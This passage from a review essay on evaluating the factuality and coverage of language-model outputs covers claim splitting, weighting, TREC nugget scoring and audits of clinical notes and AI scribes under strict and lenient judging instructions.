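Splitting can also create errors, because a claim may depend on the words around it. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer saying that the price of gold could fall by 20% to 50% or more if people no longer wanted gold jewellery. SAFE, an automatic fact-checking program, turned this into a claim that the price could fall by that amount, leaving out the condition. A checker would then be judging a forecast that the answer never made. The answer also used the word "making" to present one thing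 as the cause of another, and none of SAFE's claims included that link.

To find out how common such losses are, four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers by two language models. They found 12.7% of the claims incomplete. About half of these had lost a condition, 38% referred to something ambiguous, and 6% had lost one side of a comparison. SAFE extracted an average of 24.5 claims per answer, and these left out an average of 1.24 causal or time relations. An omitted relation can hide an error. If an answer includes two real events and a false causal link between them, the claims about the two events both pass and the answer gets a perfect score.

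Incomplete claims tend to make a text look more factual than it is. In a second set of answers, people restored the missing context and Liu and colleagues checked the claims again. The label changed for 24.9% of the repaired claims, and the number of supported claims fell sharply. If 12.7% of claims are incomplete and repair changes the label of a quarter of those, about three claims in 100 would get a different label. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers picked the second set for its many incomplete claims and missing relations.

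Their own program, VeriFact, uses several language models to look for these faults and repair them. By GPT-4o's count, 22.5% of VeriFact's claims on the second set were incomplete, compared with 56.7% of SAFE's and 70.4% of those extracted by FActScore's method. These rates are far above the 12.7% in the first study, partly because of how the researchers chose the answers, so they are more useful for comparing the programs than for estimating how often claims are incomplete.

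### Strictness moves down a level

Splitting a sentence doesn't remove the all-or-nothing rule, because each claim still passes or fails as a whole. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the made-up sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." The real Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. The table shows how the sentence would score with different splits.

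| Units judged | Units with support | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| "French mathematician"; "philosopher and food critic" | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| "French"; "mathematician"; "philosopher"; "food critic" | 2 of 4 | 50% |

In the middle row, a claim fails if any detail in it is wrong, just as a sentence does under the strict standard. An evaluator who reports the share of supported claims therefore still chooses a standard by deciding how finely to split each sentence.

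Programs split sentences into claims very differently. Wanner and colleagues applied six splitting methods to the same biographies, which 12 language models had written about 500 people. They discarded claims that the original sentences did not make, which left an average of 20.0 claims per biography with one method and 42.3 with another. The same biographies received different FActScores depending on the method. None of the methods divided the date of Alfred Hitchcock's death into day, month and year, so a biography with the right year and the wrong day would get no credit for the year.

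Wanner and colleagues prefer the finest split because it locates errors most precisely. But finer claims also lose more context, so *The Warrant Gap* (2026) concludes that neither very small nor very large claims are ideal. The best size may also depend on the model that verifies the claims, as it did in an experiment cited in *CREDENCE* (2026). Large claims don't always make a score harsher. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model that accepted claims with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them, as a lenient annotator would do with a mixed sentence.

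In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to keep a claim's context without failing the whole claim over one wrong detail. Their example sentence gives France's population as 64.5 million, as of 2026 and excluding overseas departments. If the sentence counts as one claim, a wrong year reduces its score to zero. TriQua instead records the population as the core statement and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. A model checks all three parts together and marks any that are wrong. Each part counts as one unit, so a sentence with only the year wrong would score two-thirds.

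The researchers tested this on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study. Scoring the parts separately brought the results 1.0 to 1.8 points closer to the human scores than scoring each claim as a whole, depending on which model did the checking. The gain is small, and the test favours this method because the human scores are themselves shares of small claims. The result also doesn't show whether two-thirds is the right score, since someone who needs the population in a particular year might consider a figure with the wrong year entirely wrong.

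Splitting can even make checking less accurate. When Liu and colleagues gave models short claims along with the evidence for them, the models did best by judging each claim directly. Direct judgment scored 86.2 with one model and 87.6 with another on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100. TriQua, which judges a claim by its parts, scored 85.9 and 83.5. It rejected a claim if any part failed, so it wrongly rejected more supported claims.

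People face the same difficulty with small claims. Min and colleagues examined the cases in which two FActScore annotators disagreed, and judged about 70% of them to be debatable and 21% to be due to mistakes. In one case, a biography stated that a cricketer made his Test debut for England in March 2018. Wikipedia gave 16 March as the date England called him up and the second Test as his debut, but did not date that match. Splitting this already short claim further would not settle whether Wikipedia supports the month.

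### Easy claims and important claims

A score that counts claims also rewards a system for adding easy ones. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, to write biographies that were full of obvious statements or that repeated the same safe facts in different words. One biography of the footballer Adil Rami says that he is a professional football player, belongs to a squad and plays in a league. They then scored the biographies with an automatic version of FActScore, with and without a filter that removes obvious and repeated claims.

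| Biographies by Mistral 7B | FActScore | FActScore after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mostly obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |

Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% after training on obvious statements, but less than 1% with the filter. A system can also raise its score under the strict sentence standard by filling an answer with safe sentences. Splitting sentences into claims makes the problem worse, because even an ordinary sentence can yield trivial claims, such as that *ASAP* is a TV show.

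Equal weights also hide serious errors. Suppose someone asks how many planets the solar system has, and the answer makes 20 claims, all correct except that it gives the number as nine. Its score is 95%. An evaluator could instead give each claim a weight:

Weighted score = total weight of supported claims ÷ total weight of all claims

If the number of planets counts ten times as much as any other claim, the score falls to 19 ÷ 29, or about 66%.

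*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem with 6,733 questions. GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer with the most important fact changed. It also labeled the claims in both versions as vital, okay or less important. The results below are for questions with a single correct answer.

| Measure | Original answers | Key fact falsified |
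|---|---|---|
| Supported share of all claims (FActScore) | 82.6% | 76.6% |
| Supported share of vital claims | 72.8% | 48.7% |
| Answers with at least one unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 89.5% |

FActScore fell by only six points when the answer to the question was wrong, while the score for vital claims fell by 24. The last measure separates the two groups most clearly, but it is another all-or-nothing rule, applied to the vital claims in an answer. It also fails 45% of the original answers. Some of those may contain real errors, but GPT-4o both chose and checked the vital claims, so its mistakes also affect that figure.

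The labels helped much less with open-ended requests such as "Tell me about George Washington". Falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore by about five points and the score for vital claims by about seven. GPT-4o had labeled 11 of the 29 claims in a typical answer as vital, and Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's birthplace matters more in a biography than their occupation. They considered weights that decrease steadily from the most important claim to the least, but thought this assumed too much about how people value each claim. They don't settle how to choose the weights, but suggest that the choice may depend on the question and on what users want.

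Weights don't help if the important claim is missing. In a third version of the answers, GPT-4o removed the key fact instead of falsifying it. For the single-answer questions, FActScore was 82.8%, almost the same as for the original answers, and the score for vital claims fell by less than a percentage point, to 72.2%.

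## Measuring coverage when information matches only in part

Removing the key fact from an answer hardly changed a score based on the answer's own claims, because such a score checks only the claims that are present. To detect an omission, an evaluator has to list what the text should contain and look for each item in the output. Partial matches cause problems here too, but for different pairs of sentences than when checking the answer's own claims.

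### Extra detail and missing detail

The Chicago sentence fails on strict factuality but passes on coverage, and swapping it with its reference reverses both results. In the last row of the table, each sentence has a detail the other lacks.

| Generated sentence | Reference sentence | Strict factuality | Strict coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Chicago in 1968 | Born in Chicago | 0% | 100% |
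| Born in Chicago | Born in Chicago in 1968 | 100% | 0% |
| Born in Chicago in 1968 | Born in Chicago to two teachers | 0% | 0% |

The sentences in the last row agree about the city, but neither gets credit under the strict standard. In the biography study, the generated sentence in such a pair would have counted toward the 68% of generated information absent from the reference, and the reference sentence toward the 71% of reference information missing from the output. Partial matches like this may have raised both figures.

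### Percentages, content units and nuggets

Evaluators of summaries faced this problem long before current language models. At the Document Understanding Conferences, which NIST ran in the early 2000s, assessors went through a human-written summary unit by unit and estimated how much of each unit the generated summary expressed, in steps of 20%. This gave credit for partial matches, but if the unit was "born in Chicago in 1968" and the generated summary gave only the city, the assessor had to decide whether that was 40% or 60% of the unit.

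The Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004, uses smaller units instead of percentages. Annotators compare several human summaries of the same material and list the content units they express. Each unit's weight is the number of human summaries that include it. The score is the total weight of the units in the generated summary, divided by the highest total possible with the same number of units. Suppose all four human writers give the city and only one gives the year. A generated summary with just the city scores 4 ÷ 4, or 100%, and one with just the year scores 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. Because a single well-chosen fact can earn full marks, this original score measures how well a summary chooses its content.

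TREC took another approach in a 2003 pilot, which Voorhees describes in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*. The pilot tested answers to questions such as "Who is Vlad the Impaler?" An assessor listed "information nuggets" about the subject and marked as vital those that a good answer must include. Each nugget had to be a fact that the assessor could judge as either present or absent, so a nugget could not be partly matched. An answer could still earn partial credit by containing only some of the nuggets.

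For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the assessor listed three vital nuggets (his work as an actor, his accident and his treatment) and three others, including his activism on spinal cord injuries. One system's answer contained the first two vital nuggets and the activism. Only vital nuggets counted toward recall, or coverage, so the answer scored 2/3.

Voorhees also wanted to penalise padding, but an earlier trial had shown that assessors could not feasibly list every fact in an answer. As an example of the difficulty, she asks how many facts there are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". The pilot instead penalised length beyond an allowance of 100 characters, excluding spaces, for each nugget found, vital or not. The Reeve answer had about 170 characters and an allowance of 300, so it lost nothing for the *Rear Window* fragment or for another that read "the name attraction".

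Even yes-or-no judgments varied. The following year's track used the same method, and some teams submitted identical answers twice. Voorhees lists 13 such pairs in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*. In one pair, 12 of the 64 questions received different scores, but the differences largely cancelled out, so the averages differed by only 0.012.

### How the 2024 track makes and assigns nuggets

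The TREC 2024 RAG track brought nuggets back and added a label for partial matches. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe the procedure. The list of nuggets takes the place of a reference text, and GPT-4o can build it in three steps:

1. An assessor or a language model picks out the passages that are at least related to the question.
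2. GPT-4o reads these passages in batches and keeps revising a list of up to 30 nuggets, each 12 words or shorter.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", meaning useful but not essential, and the program keeps the 20 most important.

For some topics, assessors instead edited GPT-4o's 30 suggestions, without seeing any importance labels, and chose the vital ones themselves. This took about an hour per topic. For others, they wrote the nuggets from scratch, which took about two and a half hours per topic.

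A judge then reads the whole answer and, treating the answer as the evidence, decides whether it gives each nugget full, partial or no support. When the judge is human, the assessor who prepared the list judges the answers without seeing GPT-4o's labels.

The main scores are:

All = (fully supported nuggets + 0.5 × partially supported nuggets) ÷ all nuggets

All Strict = fully supported nuggets ÷ all nuggets

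Vital Strict = fully supported vital nuggets ÷ all vital nuggets

None of these scores measures whether the rest of the answer is true or supported by its citations, which the track checks separately. An answer that contains every nugget scores 100% even if it also contains a dozen invented claims. There is also no longer a length penalty, only a limit of 400 words. Longer answers tended to score higher, but one submission that averaged 97 words per answer had a Vital Strict score of 0.43, while another that averaged 373 words scored 0.40.

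### One answer scored with two lists

Pradeep and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, which carried enslaved Africans to the Americas. According to GPT-4o's answer, rulers captured people inland, took them to the coast and sold them to Europeans for "gold, guns, and other goods". We can use the published labels to calculate the answer's scores with a fully automatic list and with a list that an assessor edited and applied.

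| | GPT-4o's nuggets and labels | Edited nuggets, assessor's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nuggets (vital) | 15 (9) | 18 (6) |
| Full support | 6 | 5 |
| Partial support | 7 | 0 |
| No support | 2 | 13 |
| All | 63% | 28% |
| All Strict | 40% | 28% |
| Vital Strict | 44% | 17% |

The strict standard lowers the score for all nuggets by 23 points with GPT-4o's labels but doesn't change it with the assessor's, because the assessor never chose partial support.

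Both lists include the nugget "African rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts". GPT-4o labeled it fully supported, and the assessor labeled it unsupported. Partial support seems the best label, because the answer mentions the coast but no forts. GPT-4o was too strict with the nugget about the exchange of slaves for firearms. It labeled that nugget only partially supported, although the answer mentions guns and the assessor gave full support to a nearly identical nugget.

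The lists also divide the information differently. Before editing, one vital nugget was that rulers sold "war captives, criminals, and debtors". The assessor split it into three okay nuggets, and the answer contains none of them. This omission would therefore count once in All Strict before editing and three times afterwards. It would affect Vital Strict only before editing.

### People and GPT-4o on the same nuggets

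In that example, both the list and the judge change. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of the judge by having GPT-4o label the same nuggets that the assessors labeled, for 45 submissions on 56 topics. The table shows coverage calculated from the published share of each label, pooled over all nuggets.

| Nuggets | Judge | Partial support | Strict coverage | Half-credit coverage | Lenient coverage |
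|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by assessors, 36 topics | Assessors | 6.6% | 35.6% | 38.9% | 42.2% |
| Edited by assessors, 36 topics | GPT-4o | 18.7% | 27.2% | 36.6% | 45.9% |
| Written by assessors, 20 topics | Assessors | 3.5% | 33.6% | 35.4% | 37.1% |
| Written by assessors, 20 topics | GPT-4o | 17.6% | 24.6% | 33.4% | 42.2% |

Pradeep and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is somewhat stricter than the assessors, although they warn that another model or prompt might behave differently. Their conclusion holds under the strict standard, where GPT-4o's coverage scores are eight or nine points lower than the assessors', but under the lenient standard GPT-4o's scores are higher. With half credit for partial matches, the two sets of scores are within about two points of each other. For citations in the same track, the scores were closest under the strict standard.

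The assessors used the partial label far less often for nuggets than for citations, where they chose it for about a quarter of sentences. Nuggets are shorter than most sentences, so they contain less that can match only in part. Length can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o found partial support for nearly a fifth of the same nuggets.

Assessors rarely chose the middle label, so the all-or-nothing standard makes little difference to their scores for whole systems. In the first results, on 21 topics, giving half credit for vital nuggets raised one leading submission's score from 0.637 to 0.653. With GPT-4o's nuggets and labels, the same change raised that submission's score from 0.446 to 0.562. Half credit left the assessors' top three in the same order and moved the organisers' GPT-4o baseline from sixth to fourth.

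The fully automatic method ranked systems much as people did. For Vital Strict, Kendall's tau was 0.89 on topics with edited nuggets and 0.73 on topics where assessors wrote their own. Agreement within individual topics was weaker. With edited nuggets, the average tau within a topic was 0.49, but it rose to 0.66 when GPT-4o did only the labeling, using the assessors' list of nuggets. Much of the disagreement about a particular answer therefore comes from deciding what it should have contained.

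### Why Vital Strict is the main measure

Pradeep and colleagues made Vital Strict the primary score in 2024 without explaining the choice. Upadhyay and colleagues kept it in 2025, saying the 2024 track had found it best suited to evaluating answers. But in the published correlations, All Strict matched the human rankings slightly better than Vital Strict did, with a tau of 0.90 for edited nuggets and 0.76 for nuggets written by assessors.

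The measure follows the logic of the 2003 method. If a good answer must contain the vital nuggets, an answer shouldn't be able to make up for a missing one with several optional facts. The strict rule also restores the original yes-or-no decision. However, an answer that contains most of a vital nugget scores no better on it than an answer that ignores the subject. The measure also depends heavily on which nuggets are labeled vital. GPT-4o gave that label to 72.5% of its nuggets over all 301 topics, while human assessors gave it to about 60% of theirs on the topics they handled.

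### Counting sub-topics

The longer requests of 2025 combine several topics, so Upadhyay and colleagues added a second measure. They divide each request into sub-topics and assign every nugget to one of them. A sub-topic counts as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its nuggets.

| Nugget | Sub-topic | Support in the answer | Sub-topic covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial (vital) | Athlete compensation | Full | Yes |
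| Events such as the Olympics foster national pride (vital) | Cultural influence | Partial | No |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management (vital) | Business influences | Partial | No |
| Major leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsorship and merchandise | Business influences | None | No |
| Sport fosters social cohesion and community identity | Societal impact | Full | Yes |

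For these five nuggets, Vital Strict is 1/3, and the answer covers two of the four sub-topics. Half credit for partial support would raise the score for vital nuggets to 2/3. The sub-topic measure counts a sub-topic as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its nuggets, even if it lacks all the others. That nugget can be okay rather than vital, as with societal impact. Several partly supported nuggets on the same sub-topic do not cover it.

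Sub-topic coverage tends to be much higher than the Vital Strict score, because one complete fact is enough to cover a sub-topic. When assessors judged 20 submissions on 22 requests, the best submission had a Vital Strict score of 0.39 and covered 70% of sub-topics. The two measures also rank answers differently, since an answer can cover every sub-topic and still leave out most of the vital nuggets. The submission in third place by Vital Strict was ninth by sub-topic coverage.

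### When the system never had the information

All these measures count an omission against the system, whether or not its sources contained the missing fact. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases. When a patient leaves hospital, a physician writes a discharge summary that recounts the stay and sets out what should happen next. Dua and colleagues gave the earlier clinical notes from each of 200 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III, a research database, to two language models, the general-purpose Llama-3.3-70B and the medical Med42-v2-70B. The models wrote their own summaries without seeing the physician's.

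Another model, GPT-OSS 120B, split both summaries into single facts and checked each fact against the notes and against the other summary. A fact failed a check if even one detail was missing or changed. The table gives the results for Llama, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Result of the two checks | Physician's facts (33,522) | Llama's facts (10,417) |
|---|---|---|
| In the notes and in the other summary | 6.2% | 31.1% |
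| In the notes only | 12.6% | 34.3% |
| In the other summary only | 1.5% | 9.1% |
| In neither | 79.7% | 25.5% |

About 60% of Llama's facts would count as unsupported if they were checked only against the physician's summary. More than half of those facts are in the notes, but the physician left them out. About 35% of Llama's facts have no support in the notes. For Med42, 72% of facts were absent from the physician's summary, and more than half of those had support in the notes.

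Llama's coverage looks dismal at first, because its summaries contain only 7.8% of the physician's facts. But the notes support only 18.8% of those facts, so a summary that reproduced every one of them and added nothing else would still have a coverage of just 18.8%. Restricting the denominator to facts the model could have found gives a fairer measure:

Coverage of available facts = physician's facts in both the notes and the output ÷ physician's facts in the notes

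By this measure, Llama covered 33% and Med42 covered 43%. Both models still left out most of the relevant information they had, so missing input explains only part of the low coverage. Of the physician's facts that Llama omitted, 86% had no support in the notes.

A fact without support in the notes may still be correct. The physician may have decided that day on a follow-up appointment, learned something from the patient or drawn a conclusion that nobody had written down. The strict check may also overstate how much was missing, because the program divides long notes into chunks and requires a single chunk to support the whole fact. A fact whose details are split between two chunks can therefore fail. Clinicians who checked the program's judgments largely agreed with them, but Dua and colleagues have not yet measured how much clinicians agree with each other.

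Even for single facts, the result depends on the direction of comparison. Among facts supported by the notes, 3,240 from Llama's summaries were also in the physician's, but only 2,091 from the physician's summaries were in Llama's. The program extracts facts from each summary separately, so the two counts need not match. They may differ because Llama's facts were less specific, so the physician's fuller facts contained them, but Llama's did not contain the physician's.

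Dua and colleagues average these two counts into a single overlap score, which can obscure the difference between factuality and coverage. Med42 covered more of the available facts than Llama but had a lower average overlap on supported content, 0.236 against 0.255. This is partly because Med42 also included more facts that the physician had left out, which the overlap score counts as disagreement even though the notes support them.

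## Clinical notes reviewed again under a different standard

Dua and colleagues used a language model to check medical summaries, but Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had 50 doctors check clinical notes sentence by sentence. GPT-4 had written most of the notes from transcripts of consultations, mainly mock ones with actors as patients. The doctors judged 12,999 note sentences and found hallucinations in 191 (1.47%). They also checked 49,590 transcript sentences and found that the notes had left out 1,712 that mattered (3.45%).

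Two doctors reviewed each note. They had to pass a questionnaire on the method before starting, and earned £5 per note. They labeled a note sentence a hallucination if the transcript contained no evidence for it, and a transcript sentence an omission if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or care, and minor otherwise. When the two doctors disagreed, a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience decided. The article doesn't report how often they disagreed.

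This rule does not settle how to label a sentence that is only partly supported. If the transcript supports a drug but not its dose, a doctor could reasonably call the sentence evidenced or not. The problem may have come up less often than in the Wikipedia biographies, because several of the GPT-4 prompts called for bullet points and broken phrases, which hold fewer claims than full sentences. The rule is firm, however, that speculation in a note about the cause of a condition is a hallucination unless the transcript explicitly supports that cause.

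Counting only errors graded as major lowers the hallucination rate to 0.65% and the omission rate to 0.58%, so omissions no longer have the higher rate. Major omissions still outnumber major hallucinations by 286 to 84 because the transcripts have almost four times as many sentences as the notes. The transcripts also include greetings and small talk, so the 3.45% omission rate is not the share of relevant information that the notes missed.

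The 1.47% is an average over 18 experiments with very different prompts. One of them, in which GPT-4 listed the facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Another used clinician-written notes, which had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's and fewer omissions. The 1.47% is also a share of sentences, not notes. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so 191 hallucinated sentences could affect as many as 42% of the 450 notes, or about 35% if the errors were independent.

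All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from the company's product. The senior clinicians who settled disagreements were also on its team. Asgari and colleagues disclose their employment but declare no competing interests. They did not have the same notes judged under a second standard, so we can't tell how much the standard they used affected their figures.

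### Accepting clinical inference as support

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) assessed the same clinical notes under two rules. They work for Augnito, which develops clinical documentation software. A language model wrote the notes from 100 anonymised consultation transcripts. It used the standard SOAP format, which covers what the patient reports (subjective), what the clinician finds (objective), the assessment and the plan. A second model judged whether each claim in a note was supported or hallucinated.

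The judge's first instruction was to reject any claim the transcript did not directly state, and the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. The second was to accept paraphrases, standard summary phrases and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw, and the rate fell to 9.1%. The table shows some of the judgments from the case of a patient who had burning stomach pain and had taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months.

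| Claim | What was said in the consultation | Literal judge | Inference-aware judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea without emesis | Some nausea, no vomiting | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Takes lisinopril | Takes Zestril, a brand of lisinopril | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Peptic ulcer disease caused by anti-inflammatory drugs | The doctor stopped the ibuprofen and ordered tests but named no diagnosis | Hallucinated | Supported |
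| Consider specialist referral if symptoms persist | Nothing about a referral | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Allergic to sulfonamides | Allergic to penicillin | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

The first two rows involve little clinical inference. "Emesis" means vomiting, and most of the guidelines described earlier would accept a synonym. The literal judge was therefore stricter than an ordinary strict annotator, and correcting that accounts for part of the 26-point drop.

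The ulcer and the referral are harder cases. A clinician might well infer the ulcer, but the doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study would presumably have marked its stated cause as a hallucination. The referral may be good medical practice, but the doctor never proposed it, and a colleague reading the note would think the doctor had.

Vachhani and colleagues changed more than the rule on inference. The second judge could consult a database of medical terms and drug names, and could use evidence from any part of the consultation to support a claim in any section of the note. It was instructed to label a claim "hallucinated" only as a last resort. The experiment measures the combined effect of all these changes.

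Vachhani and colleagues maintain that judges still reject real fabrications under the new rule. Their examples are the sulfonamide allergy and a family history of colorectal cancer, which both judges rejected, but neither claim is in the note printed in the appendix. The note does include a "15 pack-year history" of smoking. A pack-year means smoking a pack a day for a year, but the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. The published judgments don't cover this claim, but they show the second judge accepting "in no acute distress" on the grounds that the patient's vital signs were normal, although the transcript contains no vital signs.

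Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%, close to the second judge's 9.1%. Vachhani and colleagues take this as confirmation that the second standard is nearer to clinical judgment, but the paper doesn't give the annotators' instructions. If they were told to accept inference, as the second judge was, the match shows only that people and a model can apply the same rule with similar results, whereas if they were free to choose, it is some evidence of what clinicians accept. The paper also doesn't report how many annotators there were or how well they agreed, and its acknowledgements name a single doctor as having verified the notes.

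### An audit of three AI scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *One note in three*. They audited three commercial AI scribes, programs that turn a consultation into a draft note for the clinician to sign. The scribes produced 565 notes from 142 mock, simulated or scripted consultations, without access to patient records.

Language models did almost all of the checking. Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, usually for one kind of error at a time, and proposed 13,678 candidate errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute every remaining candidate by comparing the note with the transcript, and a third model decided when they disagreed. This panel confirmed 618 findings in 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure. The findings include repeats and represent roughly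 265 distinct errors.

Some of these errors are serious. A clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose. Notes from several telephone consultations described physical examinations that could not have taken place. In another case, the patient's name was inaudible and the note gave it as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Access to the patient record might have prevented invented names like this one, but Fox and colleagues calculate that 24.8% of notes would still have a failure if all invented identities and dates were excluded.

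### Two opposite meanings of "strict"

The instruction that Fox and colleagues call strict made it hard for the panel to accept an error. Each model had to refute a candidate error "if at all defensible" or if the model was uncertain. This lowers the reported error rate, whereas a strict rule for accepting a sentence as supported raises it.

| Standard | Rule | Effect on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
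| Strict about support | A sentence passes only if the evidence backs all of it | Higher |
| Lenient about support | A sentence passes if the evidence backs any of it | Lower |
| Strict about errors | An error counts only if the reviewer can't reasonably dismiss it | Lower |
| Lenient about errors | An error counts if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected | Higher |

The two kinds of strictness treat doubtful details differently. Under a strict support rule, the Chicago sentence fails because of its extra year, but a reviewer who is strict about errors may dismiss the year as immaterial.

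The word "strict" can therefore describe nearly opposite treatments of inference. The scribe audit's strict instruction lists "justified clinical inference" among the reasons to dismiss a candidate, so the inferred ulcer would probably pass that review. Vachhani and colleagues' literal judge, which was strict about support, rejected it. On this point, the audit's strict instruction resembles Vachhani and colleagues' more permissive one, and each produces the lower rate in its own study.

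### The same candidates under two instructions

To measure how much the instruction affected the results, Fox and colleagues drew 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review every candidate again. The model, settings and evidence stayed the same. Under the new instruction, the model had to decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected before the note entered the record, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

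| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates confirmed | Notes with at least one confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The first column of percentages gives the share of suspected errors that the model upheld, so 79.0% is not an error rate for the scribes. The last column is closer to what a buyer would see. There, the figure rose from roughly one in four flagged notes to nearly all of them under the lenient instruction.

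Under the lenient instruction, Claude Opus 5 confirmed 902 candidates that it had refuted under the strict one, and refuted none that it had confirmed. It also confirmed every candidate that the full panel had confirmed on these notes. The choice of model mattered less than the instruction, but GPT-5.5 still flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the strict instruction. Adding GPT-5.5 and the tiebreaker to Claude Opus 5 left the share of flagged notes at 27.8%, because five notes lost their flags and five others gained them.

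Confirmed errors also clustered within notes. The sampled notes averaged about 11 candidates each, so if Claude Opus 5's strict confirmations had been independent, about two-thirds of the notes would have had at least one. The observed share was well under half that. Repeated reports of the same error and differences in the number of candidates per note explain some of the clustering.

The instruction affected some errors far more than others. The gap was widest for information under the wrong heading, where the strict panel confirmed 4.3% of candidates and the lenient reviewer confirmed 88.5%. The transcript can fully support such information, so a support rule would not count it as an error. The strict panel confirmed wrong doses and invented facts comparatively often, because a reviewer can check them against the transcript. Deciding whether a missing fact belonged in the note takes judgment,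 and in the full audit the panel confirmed only 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications.

The choice of standard also changed how the scribes compared. Under the strict standard, the share of candidates confirmed was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. The ratio fell to 1.2 under the lenient standard, and the two worst scribes switched places.

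The experiment can't show which words in the instruction caused the difference. The strict version told the model to refute when uncertain and listed several grounds for dismissal, including paraphrase, inference, documentation conventions and immateriality. It also told the model to reject candidates that misquoted or misdescribed the note. The lenient version omitted all of this and ended with a different question. Some of the added findings may therefore be real errors that the model dismissed under the strict version, while others may be faulty accusations that it accepted under the lenient one.

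### What the clinicians' checks can settle

Two clinicians judged samples of the candidates without knowing which ones the panel had confirmed. One, a physician and an author of the paper, upheld 20 of 21 confirmed findings. The other, who had no part in the study, upheld all 12 that she saw. This is reasonable evidence that the strict panel's findings were mostly real errors, but the clinicians checked only 33 of the 618, and the confidence intervals extend down to about 76%.

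The clinicians' samples also included 13 candidates that the panel had refuted, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. Their judgments on these items were closer to the lenient instruction than to the strict one. But the panel had rated these 13 as highly important before refuting them, so they don't represent refuted candidates in general. In a separate check of ten refuted omissions, the physician author judged eight and overruled the panel on none. Most of those items showed only part of the note, which makes the result hard to interpret.

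Between them, the two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items in the mixed samples. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean either that nearly all the flagged errors were real or that clinicians tend to agree with a flag once they see it. Including some deliberately false flags, much as Huang and colleagues planted errors in their test of specialists, would have helped distinguish these explanations. The clinicians also judged different items, so their agreement with each other can't be calculated. Fox and colleagues build evaluation tools, which gives them a commercial interest in the subject, but they released their prompts and verdicts so that others can repeat the audit.

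### Clinicians and an automated reviewer on the same notes

Two preprints by Bergman and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues summarise, are relevant to how reliably human reviewers can judge clinical notes. *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes* (2026) covers 385 simulated consultations in five countries. A calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI-written notes. Clinicians who reviewed the notes without its help found errors in 6.2%. All the authors have ties to the company whose scribe they tested.

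Both the reviewer and the standard changed in this comparison. The clinicians may have missed the additional errors or thought them too small to record, and some of the automated reviewer's findings may have been false alarms. Any of these could have contributed to the 18-point gap, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of an instruction than the re-review of the scribes' notes.

In the other preprint, *Are automated documentation-error judges fit to measure ambient AI scribes?* (2026), ten clinicians decided whether flagged errors were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. The near-unanimous approval in the scribe audit therefore looks less secure, because eight more clinicians might not have approved the same items. A majority vote of clinicians would also be an unreliable reference for choosing between the strict and lenient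 instructions.

### How large the effect is, and why it doesn't identify the right standard

The scribe audit gives the best estimate of the effect of an instruction alone. Replacing the instruction raised the share of confirmed candidates by 69.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 65.5 to 73.6). This is an 8.5-fold increase, but that figure is less informative because a rate that starts at 9.3% can't rise more than about elevenfold.

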